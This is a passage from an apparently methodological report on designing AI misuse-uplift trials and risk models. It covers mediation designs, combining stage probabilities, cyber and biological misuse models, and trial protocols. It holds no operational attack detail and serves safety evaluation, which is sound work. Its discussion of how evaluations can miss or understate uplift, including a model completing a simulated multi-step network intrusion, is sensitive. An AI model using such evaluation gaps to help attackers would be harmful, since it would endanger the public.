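| Does AI help when materials are supplied? (20% and 24%) | 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1824) ÷ 0.04² | about 1,700 |
| Do the two effects differ? (8 and 4 points) | 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.1056 + 0.1600 + 0.1824) ÷ 0.04² | about 2,400 |

Estimating the eliminated effect with this precision would take about 9,500 people in total, roughly 60 times as many as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. With 180 people per arm, an estimate of 4 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +14.

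Other questions about the step need far fewer participants. AI multiplies the success rate by 3.0 when the step is open and by 1.2 when materials are supplied, and about 360 people per arm would be enough to show that these two ratios differ. Two effects can be equal as ratios but unequal as differences, so comparing ratios is a different test from comparing differences, and researchers should choose the scale before they see the data. Showing that AI raises the share of people who obtain materials from 20% to 50% would take only about 36 people per arm. It therefore makes sense to record who reaches the step in the open arms of any trial, and to add supplied arms only when a decision depends on what happens after the step.

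### When a supplied step differs from an earned one

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, call the new assumption *consistency*. A participant's result must depend on whether she has the step, not on whether she got it herself or from the researchers. If this fails, researchers can still use the supplied arms to measure the effect of supplying the step, but not to learn how AI produces its effect when they don't intervene.

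Consistency fails if people learn by doing the step. Suppose that people learn much about the task by looking for materials. Those who are given materials by the researchers don't learn this, so only 12% of them succeed without AI. With AI, 20% succeed, because the AI can explain some of what they missed. The effect with materials supplied is now 8 points, the same as the total effect, so the eliminated effect is zero. The trial therefore seems to show that obtaining materials has nothing to do with the uplift. Supplying a step also saves participants time, which they can spend on later steps.

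Researchers can test for learning by splitting the supplied arms, giving some people only the materials and others the materials plus an explanation of how somebody found and chose them. If the second group does better, the materials alone left out something useful.

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) argue in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* that experiments on mediators improve on purely statistical mediation analysis but still face serious threats to inference. One threat is that manipulating one step often changes others. Giving participants a box of materials, for instance, also shows them which method the researchers have in mind, which supplies part of the plan. If AI would have helped with planning, the box removes that benefit as well as the benefit in obtaining materials, and the researchers wrongly attribute both to materials.

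Researchers can respond to this in several ways. They can measure the other steps, for example by asking everyone for a written plan just after the materials arrive, and see whether supplying materials changed the plans. They can supply the step in two ways, for example as a ready-made kit and as a large inventory that participants must choose from, and check whether AI's effect is the same with both. They can use a gentler manipulation, which Imai and colleagues recommend for this reason. Finally, they can drop the claim about mechanism and report only the controlled direct effect.

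### The parallel design

A common approach, the *causal chain*, uses one experiment to measure how the treatment affects the step and another to measure how the step affects the outcome. Imai and colleagues warn that both average effects can be positive while the indirect effect is negative. Suppose the step is adopting a demanding method. Of every 100 people, 40 are experts who already use it, and it raises their success rate by 50 percentage points. The other 60 are novices who adopt it only on the AI's advice, and it lowers their success rate by 10 points. The AI raises adoption by 60 points and the method raises success by 14 points on average, so multiplying the two effects suggests a gain of 8.4 points. The true indirect effect is a loss of 6 points, because only the novices change their method and they do worse with it.

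Their *parallel design* instead splits one sample at random into two experiments. Researchers randomise only the treatment in the first, and both the treatment and the step in the second. The four-arm trial is a simple case in which the second experiment uses only one value of the step. A full version would add two arms in which the researchers block the step, though these would waste participants if nobody can succeed without it.

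The parallel design identifies the total effect and the controlled direct effects. To get the natural indirect effect, analysts must also assume that the treatment and the step don't interact for any individual. An average interaction of zero is not enough, as Imai and colleagues show with a constructed population of two equally common types of people whose interactions cancel out. The formula gives an indirect effect of zero for this population, when the true value is 100 percentage points. Researchers can test whether the interaction is zero on average, but not whether it is zero for each person.

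Without that assumption, the design gives a range. In a simulated population based on an experiment about immigration news, the true indirect effect was 30 points. Randomising only the news story left a range from −17.5 to +82.5 points, and the parallel design narrowed it to between +9 and +69, enough to show that the effect is positive. The design doesn't always narrow the range, however. In the materials example, adding supplied arms would leave the earlier range for the natural direct effect at −4 to +16 points, because those arms don't show how well AI would work for the particular people who can find materials unaided.

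### The crossover design

In the *crossover design*, each person goes through both conditions. In the first period, researchers randomise AI access and record whether each person reaches the step and whether she succeeds. In the second period, they reverse her access but hold the step at its first-period value.

In the materials example, suppose 1,000 people first work without AI and 200 of them obtain materials. In the second period all 1,000 have AI, but only those 200 have materials, and 48 succeed. This 4.8% success rate is E[Y(1, M(0))], which an ordinary trial can never observe. Subtracting it from the 12% success rate of people who have AI in the first period gives the natural indirect effect of 7.2 points. People who start with AI keep their materials but lose the AI in the second period, and their results give the 6.0 points of Pearl's version of the indirect effect.

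The calculation assumes that nothing carries over from the first period to the second. People usually do a task better the second time, and they will remember what the AI told them. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) calls this assumption strong even for survey questions, and suggests interviewing people again weeks later, at greater cost. Imai and colleagues cite a survey on immigration that found little carry-over after about two weeks. But people are less likely to forget a laboratory skill in two weeks than a survey question.

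Researchers can partly test for carry-over by leaving the step free for a random subgroup in the second period. If there is no carry-over, people in that subgroup who now have AI for the first time should succeed 12% of the time, like people who had it from the start. If 18% succeed, practice has helped them.

Imai and colleagues propose a design for studying hiring discrimination that suggests a way around the problem. Researchers would take real résumés from Black applicants and send them to some employers unchanged and to others with white-sounding names. The qualifications stay the same in both conditions, but no employer sees the same résumé twice. An uplift trial could similarly collect plans for harmless tasks, written without AI, and give each plan to two new participants, one with AI access and one without. The difference in their results would measure how much AI helps with the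 later work when people start from unaided plans. This design assumes that people work as well from a stranger's plan as from their own, and it removes the usual link between a planner's skill and her skill at the later work.

### Encouraging people instead of supplying them

Researchers can't directly assign some intermediate steps. For example, they can't make a participant understand a subject, but they can offer a tutorial to a random half of the participants. Imai and colleagues develop *encouragement designs* for such cases. The encouragement must affect success only through the step, and it must not make anyone less likely to complete it.

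In a hypothetical trial, a tutorial raises the share of participants without AI who understand the task from 20% to 35%, and the share who succeed from 4% to 7%. Dividing the 3-point rise in success by the 15-point rise in understanding gives an estimate that understanding raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, but only for people who understood the task because of the tutorial. AI may change who these people are, so comparing the effect of understanding with and without AI could mean comparing different people. In the simulated population based on the immigration experiment, encouragement could change the intermediate step for 73% of people in the treatment arm and 39% in the control arm. The design generally gives only a range for the indirect effect among people whose intermediate step can be changed by encouragement.

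It also needs more participants. Detecting the rise from 4% to 7% would take about 900 people per arm. If researchers could supply the step outright and raise success from 4% to 20%, they would need about 60 per arm. Imai and colleagues also describe a crossover version, in which researchers encourage people in the second period to reach the same value of the step as in the first, but it too requires that nothing carries over between periods.

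### AI at some stages only

Researchers can also leave the step alone and randomise when people have the AI. In the materials example, with one period for obtaining materials and another for the later work, the results would be:

| When AI is available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 4% |
| Only while obtaining materials | 10% |
| Only during later work | 4.8% |
| Throughout | 12% |

The natural indirect effect, which is the difference between having AI throughout and having it only during later work, is 7.2 points. The natural direct effect, which is the difference between having AI only during later work and never having it, is 0.8 points. A study would need about 230 people per arm to detect the indirect effect and about 10,300 per arm to detect the direct effect.

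To interpret these differences as natural effects, researchers must assume that early access to AI affects later work only through the materials. But participants may also use what they learned from the AI or notes they kept of its answers. If they know they are about to lose access, they may ask about the later work in advance. Researchers can reduce these problems by limiting early questions to the early task and collecting notes at the end of each stage, but they can't erase what people remember. They also need a clear boundary between stages, because people who return to an earlier step may no longer have the AI access they had the first time.

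Even if the assumption fails, comparing people who have AI throughout with people who have it only for later work still shows how much success would fall without AI help at the early stage. Staged access is therefore the most useful of these designs for a developer considering a restriction on its model, although a real restriction might also change how people use the model later.

### An advertising experiment that separated two channels

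Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, split a treatment in a similar way in a live advertising campaign on Meta. Adding text aimed at women to an advertisement can change who sees it by two routes. The delivery algorithm reads the text and may show the advertisement to more women, or people may respond to the text itself. One arm showed a generic advertisement. A second showed the same advertisement but added the text aimed at women to the hidden data that the algorithm reads. A third added the text to both the hidden data and the visible advertisement.

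Each arm received about 33,500 to 33,900 impressions (showings of the advertisement). Women received 34.49% of them in the first arm, 36.56% in the second and 35.86% in the third.

| Effect on women's share of impressions | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Through the algorithm (indirect) | +2.07 points | 1.84 |
| Through the visible text (direct) | −0.68 points | 2.12 |
| Total | +1.39 points | 2.19 |

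None of these effects is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the indirect effect runs from about −1.5 to +5.7 points, so the experiment doesn't support Pal and Susarla's claim that about three-quarters of the shift is algorithmic. They got that figure by dividing 2.07 by the sum of the two estimates' absolute values. Their simulation is better evidence for the design. In 1,000 rounds with a true direct effect of zero, it estimated that effect at −0.09 points and the indirect one at +18.45.

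The large number of impressions gave less precision than you might expect. The algorithm's behaviour varied over time, which made the standard errors about five times what they would have been if the impressions had been independent. An uplift trial can have the same problem when participants share a team or a laboratory session.

The design also requires the algorithm to behave the same way in the second and third arms. It may not have, because people's responses to the visible text could have changed what the algorithm did next. Pal and Susarla consider this a likely explanation for the negative direct effect.

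They acknowledge that their middle arm gives only a population-average split, much like the interventional effects in the previous section. For uplift, such a split can reverse the answer. In the skill example, 70% of people reach the step with AI. If researchers instead gave the step to a random 70% of people without AI, 21% would succeed, the same as in the control arm. The indirect effect would appear to be zero and the direct effect 2 points, when in fact the indirect effect is 2 points and the direct effect is zero. Giving people AI only until they reach the step would produce the correct 23%, because the same people would reach it as with full access.

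### Starting from a checkpoint

A trial can also start participants partway through the work, all from the same point, such as a common plan or a working sample. Researchers then randomise AI access from there. This identifies the controlled direct effect for people who start at that point. If researchers also randomly assign participants to different starting points, they can see which parts of the work AI helps with, even if few people would have reached the later parts alone. The Los Alamos researchers' proposal to divide laboratory work into separate segments is a version of this design.

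The checkpoint has to resemble the work people would bring to this stage. Suppose 60% of people who start with a sound sample succeed, with or without AI. Of those who start with a flawed sample, 10% succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it. A trial that gives everyone a sound sample would find no effect. But if half the people in the threat model would arrive with flawed samples, AI raises the success rate at this stage by 10 percentage points. Researchers should include some imperfect checkpoints, ideally based on work that unaided novices have produced.

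A rescue rule is a compromise in which everyone attempts each step, and anyone who fails by a fixed deadline receives a standard sample and continues. Comparing everyone as assigned remains fair, and researchers can observe everyone's later work. But this measures AI's effect when failures get rescued, so researchers should also report how many people in each arm would have succeeded without a rescue. They shouldn't compare only the rescued people, because AI affects who needs rescuing.

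### Harmless stand-ins

When a step is illegal or unsafe to test, researchers can substitute a harmless task that is difficult in similar ways. To study how AI affects people's ability to obtain materials, they might ask participants to find an ordinary, legal item that is hard to identify or locate. Randomly assigning access to AI lets them estimate its effect on the substitute task. To apply the result to the real step, they must also assume that AI would change success at both by a similar amount.

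That assumption is doubtful when the real step involves obstacles that the stand-in lacks, such as legal checks or the risk of discovery. Suppose AI raises success at finding the stand-in item from 20% to 50%, but would raise success at obtaining the real materials only from 2% to 3%. With the later success rates from the materials example, the total effect would be 0.72% − 0.40% = 0.32 percentage points, not the 8 points estimated from the stand-in. The stand-in could also understate the effect, if AI were especially good at overcoming an obstacle that the stand-in left out. A model with safeguards may help with the harmless task but refuse the real one, and the stand-in would then overstate the uplift from the released product.

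Testing several stand-in tasks that differ in difficulty and type of obstacle gives some idea of how much the result depends on the choice of task. If AI's effect is similar on all of them, applying it to the real step is more reasonable, though still a judgement. If the effect varies widely, researchers should include that range in any estimate for the whole path.

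## Combining results from separate stages

Since no trial covers the whole path from deciding to attempt misuse to causing harm, an overall estimate has to combine results from several stages. The usual method is to multiply them. If success requires passing stages 1 to k in order, then

P(success) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2 | passed 1) × … × P(pass k | passed 1 to k − 1),

where the bar means "among people who". This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact when every term describes the same people in the same arm.

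In the skill example, AI helps unskilled people reach a step but has no effect afterwards. Without AI, 50% of people reach the step and 42% of those succeed, so 21% succeed overall. With AI, 70% reach it and 32.9% of those succeed, so 23% succeed overall. Comparing the 42% and 32.9% success rates between arms is misleading, but they are the right figures to multiply by the share of people who reach the step, because they describe the people who reach it in each arm.

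### Multiplying across studies

Now suppose the two stages come from separate studies with similar recruits. One finds that AI raises the share who reach the step from 50% to 70%. The other starts everyone at the step and finds that 30% succeed in both arms. Both results are correct, but their product is not:

| Source of the later success rate | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people, followed through | 50% × 42% = 21% | 70% × 32.9% = 23% | 1.1 |
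| A study that starts everyone at the step | 50% × 30% = 15% | 70% × 30% = 21% | 1.4 |
| The control arm's rate, used for both arms | 50% × 42% = 21% | 70% × 42% = 29.4% | 1.4 |

Multiplying rates from separate studies understates success in both arms but triples AI's apparent effect, from 2 percentage points to 6. The 30% rate is an average over everyone, whereas most people who reach the step unaided are skilled. As with the product method in mediation analysis, multiplying averages leaves out the covariance between a person's chances of passing the two stages. This covariance is 6 points without AI and 2 points with it, because AI weakens the link between skill and reaching the step. The product can also understate AI's effect. If AI instead got every skilled person to the step and did nothing for the unskilled, the true gain would be 5 points but the product would give 3.

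A short skill test in both studies would solve the problem here, because researchers could then multiply the stages' success rates within each skill group. This gives 40% in both arms for skilled people, and 2% without AI and 6% with it for unskilled people. The averages across the two groups are then correct, at 21% without AI and 23% with it. Researchers could also recruit the second study's participants from people who passed the first stage, keeping the arms separate.

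Sorting people into broad categories helps less. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a model of biological misuse that sets each stage's probability separately for each tier of attacker, from novices to state programmes. They argue that this accounts for the tendency of competent teams to do well at every stage. It removes differences between tiers but not within them, and the skilled and unskilled people in the skill example might all count as novices. The paper lists as an unresolved question whether such estimates capture the dependence between stages.

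### Small effects multiply

Suppose five separate studies each find that AI raises the success rate at one stage from 50% to 65%, a ratio of 1.3. If the stages are independent, the share of people who pass all five rises from 3.1% to 11.6%, and the ratio is

1.3⁵ = 3.7.

But if the same people pass every stage, the share rises from 50% to 65% and the ratio is only 1.3. The five studies would give the same results in either case.

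Statistical error makes the combined figure look better supported than it is. If each of five studies has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.7, no single study clearly shows an effect, yet the interval for the product runs from about 2.1 to 6.7. That calculation is valid if the stages are independent and so are the studies' errors. If all five studies overstate the ratio by a tenth, perhaps because they use the same easy type of task, the true product is 2.3.

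Treating stages as independent is reasonable when the factors that decide success at one stage don't affect success at the next. This is more plausible if the people are closely matched in ability, or if passing a stage depends mainly on luck or on somebody else's behaviour. Independence also assumes that the stages don't compete for the same time and money, that the quality of the work at one stage doesn't affect the next beyond whether the person passed, and that people don't get better at using the AI as they go. A separate study of a later stage would miss the effect of that practice.

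Few misuse tasks meet all these conditions. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, if the stages had been independent, we would expect about one completion of the core sequence without AI, but there were five. A report that multiplies results across stages should therefore show the combined result under strong dependence as well as under independence.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose people pass each of two stages half the time and a third stage once in 10,000 attempts. If AI made success at the first two stages certain, the overall success rate would rise from 1 in 40,000 attempts to 1 in 10,000. That is a fourfold increase, but at ten attempts a year, it would add about one success every 1,300 years.

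That reassurance holds only while the third stage remains a bottleneck. If another technology raised the success rate at that stage to 1 in 100, people with AI would succeed 1% of the time and people without it 0.25%. The ratio would still be 4, but the difference would be 100 times as large. A model that seemed harmless because of an unrelated obstacle can therefore become dangerous when that obstacle weakens, even if the model stays the same.

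Anterola and colleagues make a similar argument about biology. They divide the path into six stages and suggest that help with information may matter little as long as the physical stages remain hard. But they treat this as an assumption that needs monitoring, because design tools and laboratory automation are already making those stages easier.

They also outline a trigger for stricter safeguards, to be used once experts have supplied the missing estimates. It would apply when the estimated ratio of overall success with AI to success without it exceeded a set value, such as 2, and the uplift was concentrated at the bottleneck stages. They include the second condition because they reason that gains at the informational stages, where some tests are already saturated, would leave overall success unchanged. When overall success is calculated by multiplying the stages' success rates, that is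 true only if people already pass the informational stages almost every time. Otherwise, doubling the success rate at any stage doubles the overall rate. A bottleneck makes a small absolute increase likely, but a threshold expressed as a ratio should still count gains at other stages.

### Other routes

A chain also needs a rule for stages that people can pass in more than one way. If either of two independent routes is enough and a person can try both, then

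P(pass) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success by each route. Suppose 10% of people succeed by the established route with or without AI, and AI raises success by another route from 2% to 20%. The chance of passing the stage rises from 11.8% to 28%. A study confined to the established route would put a ratio of 1.0 into the chain instead of 2.4.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this case from one in which an attacker can try only one route. In the example, an attacker who always picked the better route would go from a 10% to a 20% chance of success. The result would be the same if attackers could try both routes but everyone who succeeded by the harder one would also have succeeded by the easier one.

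Differences in ability therefore distort the two formulas in opposite directions. When people must pass every stage, multiplying average rates underestimates how often they succeed, because able people tend to pass them all. When any one route is enough, the formula above overestimates how often people succeed, because the same able people would succeed by several routes.

AI might also open a new route or make a stage unnecessary. A chain built from past attacks can't represent these changes. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different modelling approach. Even for a known type of attack on a new target, the number of attempts without AI may be zero, so there is no ratio to calculate. A partial remedy is to give some participants a harmless task, tell them only the goal, and see whether those with AI choose different methods.

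### Deciding to try

Trials remove the first step by recruiting people who agree to attempt the task, and usually by paying them. Outside a trial, AI could encourage more people to try by making success seem likelier, or discourage them by explaining how hard the work is. The expected number of successes is

number of people who try × attempts per person × chance of success per attempt,

and a trial of people who have agreed to try measures AI's effect on only the last factor.

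In an invented example, 100 people a year make one attempt each without AI, and 1% succeed, giving one success. With AI, 1.5% of those 100 people succeed. Another 200 less able people, who would not have tried without AI, also make one attempt each, and 0.5% succeed. AI therefore raises total successes from 1 to 2.5, a ratio of 2.5, but a trial of people like the original 100 would find a ratio of only 1.5. Success per attempt would fall from 1% to 0.83%, so someone who looked only at records of attempts might conclude that AI had made attackers worse. This is the same selection problem as in the skill example, but it occurs at the start of the path, when people decide whether to try.

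Risk models include the missing step as a separate factor. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a scenario of cyberattacks on large companies in terms of the attackers and their attempts, the chance of passing each step given the steps before, and the resulting economic damage. The factors for attackers and attempts usually rest on judgement, but a harmless experiment could provide some evidence. Researchers could give a random half of a group access to AI, offer everyone a difficult optional project, and compare how many in each half start it. They would still have to assume that people decide whether to start a harmless project in roughly the way others decide whether to commit a crime.

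### From participants to offenders

A trial's participants may also differ from the offenders in the threat model. Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners recruited whoever was easy to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct outreach. Random assignment does not correct for this difference, because it only makes the trial's arms comparable with each other.

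If the trial measured the trait that differs, analysts can reweight the results. In the skill example, AI raises overall success from 2% to 6% among unskilled people and leaves it at 40% among skilled people. If 90% of offenders were unskilled, their success rate would rise from 5.8% to 9.4%, a ratio of 1.6. If 90% were skilled, it would rise from 36.2% to 36.6%, a ratio of 1.01. This method requires enough people of each type in the trial and an estimate of how common each type is among offenders.

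Reweighting can't supply traits that no participant has, such as an offender's willingness to persist for years. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that laboratory trials may understate uplift because real attempts can last longer and the people involved may be more determined. The trials may overstate uplift if their tasks are too simple or if they supply facilities that an offender would struggle to get. Secrecy could also raise or lower uplift, because an offender who can't ask a colleague for help may gain more from a chatbot but may avoid using one for fear that the company keeps records.

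Novices may not be the best people to test. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* suggests that the first people to use AI for a biological attack will probably be those who were almost capable already and needed a little extra help, rather than complete novices. If this reasonable guess is right, a trial of beginners could find no effect because the task is too hard for them even with AI, while the same model gives more experienced people the help they need to succeed. Testing people at several levels of experience would be more informative than trying to find one group that represents all offenders.

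### Two models of cyber misuse

Murray and colleagues, most of whose lead researchers work at the nonprofit SaferAI, built one of the most detailed models that chain stages together. It covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they calculate annual economic harm as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and a step is included only if failing at it would stop the attack.

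Figures for a world without useful AI come from incident data, case studies and expert review. To estimate how AI changes these figures, the researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered, discussed their answers and answered again, but only for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five fictional experts.

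A computer simulation combines the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's stated ranges, multiplying the values and repeating. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so an optimist's errors don't cancel a pessimist's. This accounts for dependence between one expert's errors. An attacker's chances at different stages can also depend on each other, so the experts estimate each step's probability given success at the one before. That is enough if passing a step means having passed all the earlier ones, and if the experts take into account that attackers who got that far are unusually able. Murray and colleagues add that tying the estimates to benchmark scores helps capture dependence between steps. That should work for dependence due to the AI's capability, but benchmark scores don't measure differences in skill between attackers.

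The ranges also have a narrower meaning than a trial's confidence interval. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, they express an expert's uncertainty assuming the model's structure is right. They would not be wider if the model left out a route or treated partial success as failure.

The main result is that the best AI systems of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI would hinder attackers. The other reason is that these experts often gave ranges that were narrower and less lopsided than those in the baseline, which lowers the average even when the most likely value stays the same. The falls are therefore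 weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

No single factor dominated across the scenarios, but attempts per attacker never contributed most. Murray and colleagues divide the uplift between factors by comparing the logarithms of their ratios. In the materials example, where 3.0 = 2.5 × 1.2, this method would attribute 83% of the uplift to obtaining materials, while the natural indirect effect is 90% of the total. Because the methods give different shares, a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

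In the one scenario where both groups gave estimates, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6% on average. The gap came from quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. So the weakest estimates were of quantities that trials don't measure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The "state of the art" they assumed, a model that solved 55% of Cybench, is also out of date. Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% by July 2026.

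Anterola and colleagues' own cyber model also multiplies together estimates for attacks, success and harm, then adjusts for how openly a developer releases the AI. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in expected harm. About 73% of this comes from high-volume attacks such as phishing by less skilled attackers. The calculation assumes that AI does not help defenders. If better defence prevented three-quarters of the harm from those attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion a year.

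Every figure scales with an estimate of the annual cost of cybercrime, which is $500 billion with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying this estimate alone across its interval moves the headline figure from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose the remaining inputs as illustrative assumptions and did not run a simulation to combine the uncertainties. The only conclusion they hold firmly is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year, and even this depends on their assumptions about how much AI increases the number and success rate of attacks.

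For the more skilled criminal groups in the model, the headline result comes from a simulated company network, where Mythos Preview completed a whole 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs, rather than from multiplying results for separate steps. Testing the full sequence avoids assumptions about how the steps depend on each other. But it measures how Mythos Preview performs alone on a practice network, not how much it helps people or whether an attack would succeed against a real company.

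### Why biology is harder to model

Anterola and colleagues give no figure for biological harm. In cybersecurity, researchers can use incident records and practice networks to correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their number, success rate and damage are hypothetical. Experts can estimate a number for each stage, but nobody can check the product of those estimates against real events.

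GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by Righetti, who also worked on the laboratory trial, uses a deliberately simple model to estimate how a test result would change overall risk. Given a hypothetical gain of 10 percentage points among science and engineering undergraduates, for example, the model combines historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events to convert that gain into a change in risk. The report states the conversion openly, so readers can replace a factor they disagree with, but the historical record behind it is still sparse.

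Ho and Berg, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, question whether developers' tests measure the obstacles that matter. They examined the biological risk evaluations, if any, of eight AI companies. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These benchmarks leave out two obstacles that sceptics consider decisive: physical skills that people learn only by practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg conclude that the evaluations were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons.

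They don't conclude that the risk is low. They note that many people already have access to laboratories, that virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles, and that a test that doesn't cover an obstacle can't show that the obstacle will continue to prevent misuse. They therefore think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already called for more precise accounts of how AI adds to the risk of physical harm, and for tests with clear controls and realistic conditions.

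SecureBio responds to this kind of criticism without naming Epoch AI. It accepts that benchmarks may not reflect the real obstacles and that well-run laboratory trials provide stronger evidence. But it says a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, compared with millions for an adequate trial, and researchers can rerun it on every new model. It also argues that a low score can help rule out a danger if the testers got the best performance they could from the model.

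The argument about ruling out danger is sound when the help consists of passing on knowledge. A model can't pass on knowledge it lacks, so its score can put an upper limit on how much it could contribute at a stage that depends on that knowledge. The score doesn't limit other kinds of help or measure the probability that a person passes the stage, so a benchmark score of 50% can't be used as a 50% chance of passing when combining stages.

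SecureBio's more ambitious proposal is to look for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory. Researchers would use chat logs from a trial to find where the AI's advice failed or succeeded, then test newer models on matching questions. They could then check whether a newer model still makes a mistake that held people back, without running another laboratory trial. Predicting the change in overall success is harder, since people who get past one mistake may fail at the next stage, and the relation between scores and success may change as models improve. Researchers could test the idea by using benchmark scores to predict the result of the next laboratory trial and publishing the prediction before the trial begins.

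## Writing the protocol and judging the result

Each choice described so far can change a study's result, and some can reverse it. Researchers therefore need to write these choices down before the first participant starts, in enough detail that an outsider can compare the plan with the final report. Drug trials have a standard framework for this, and uplift studies can use most of it.

### The estimand framework

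The framework comes from ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also called E9(R1). ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation, agrees technical rules for drug trials with regulators in several regions. ICH asks researchers to state the trial's objective first, then turn it into an estimand, then choose a way to estimate it. Finally, they run sensitivity analyses to see whether the estimate holds up if the method's assumptions are wrong. It warns against letting the choice of data or method determine the question.

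A full description of an estimand covers five things: the treatment and its alternative, the population, the outcome for each person, how to handle events after assignment, and the summary measure that compares the arms. ICH uses the term *intercurrent events* for things that happen after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. If a patient starts taking a second drug, her later test results no longer reflect the first drug alone. If a patient dies, there are no later results. Missing data are a separate problem because the outcome exists but nobody recorded it.

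ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and researchers can use a different one for each event.

| Strategy | Rule | Example from an uplift study |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the outcome whatever happened | Someone who ignores the AI still counts in the AI arm |
| Composite | Make the event part of the outcome | Giving up counts as failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome as if the event had not happened | Success rates if no control participant could reach a chatbot |
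| While on treatment | Use the outcome up to the event | Progress until the day a developer changed the model |
| Principal stratum | Study only people who would, or would not, have the event | AI's effect on people who would finish a plan with or without it |

The treatment policy strategy corresponds to intention-to-treat analysis. A hypothetical strategy needs careful wording. ICH points out that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. Similarly, "if control participants had not used AI" could mean that the researchers blocked it or that nobody wanted it.

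ICH warns that the treatment policy strategy can mislead when researchers want to show that two treatments are alike, because patients who stop or switch drugs can make the groups' results more similar. A developer trying to show that its model adds no risk faces the same problem, so it should define a second estimand that accounts for events such as control participants using a forbidden chatbot.

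According to ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, a summary for the drug industry, researchers using the framework should also report how many intercurrent events of each kind occurred in each arm, and when. If they change the estimand, they should amend the protocol. In December 2025, six years after ICH adopted the addendum, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) listed topics that still required clarification.

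### A protocol for an invented study

Intermediate steps fit into the framework's description of the treatment, since it has no separate line for them. ICH gives the example of "intervention A added to background therapy B, dosed as required". An uplift protocol can likewise specify "AI access added to supplied materials" or "AI access, with participants finding their own materials". Under the framework, these are two different treatments.

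Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a new model without extra safeguards for biology. It commissions a trial that uses a harmless laboratory task. The details and figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the estimand | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults with a science degree, no laboratory training and some experience with chatbots |
| Treatment | Twelve weeks' access to one fixed version of the new model, without refusals, plus everything the comparison group has |
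| Comparison | Internet search and an older model that anyone can already download |
| Outcome | Completing the task within twelve weeks, as judged by assessors who don't know the participant's arm |
| Summary measure | Difference in success rates with a 95% interval, alongside both rates and their ratio |

The protocol then has a line for each step:

| Step | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to try | Supplied (everyone has agreed to take part) | The trial can't observe a decision to attempt misuse |
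| Finding information | Left free | The new model may improve on searching |
| Planning | Left free, with a written plan collected from everyone in week 2 | Help with planning should count towards the result |
| Getting help from other people | Blocked | The threat model concerns someone who works alone for fear of discovery |
| Obtaining materials | Randomised (half of each arm receives a kit, and half must find harmless stand-in items) | The developer is concerned about people with and without materials |
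| Access to a laboratory | Supplied | Safety |
| Hands-on work | Left free | This may be the main obstacle |
| Use | Blocked (the trial stops at a finished product) | Safety |

The main estimand concerns the people who must find their own items. If L = 1 means that a person has a laboratory and H = 0 that nobody may help her, it is

E[Y(1, L = 1, H = 0) − Y(0, L = 1, H = 0)].

Information, plans and materials don't appear in the formula because they vary freely. When researchers report the result, they should list everything that does appear, along with the stand-in items and the first and last steps of the path.

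The developer decides in advance that an increase of 5 percentage points would change its decision, and expects 4% of the comparison group to succeed. If the new model adds nothing, the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance that the whole interval lies below 5 points is roughly

7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.05² = 240.

ICH advises particular care when taking figures for the sample size calculation from studies that may have had a different estimand. If the planners took the comparison group's success rate, say 20%, from a trial that supplied materials, they would calculate that they needed about 1,000 people per group.

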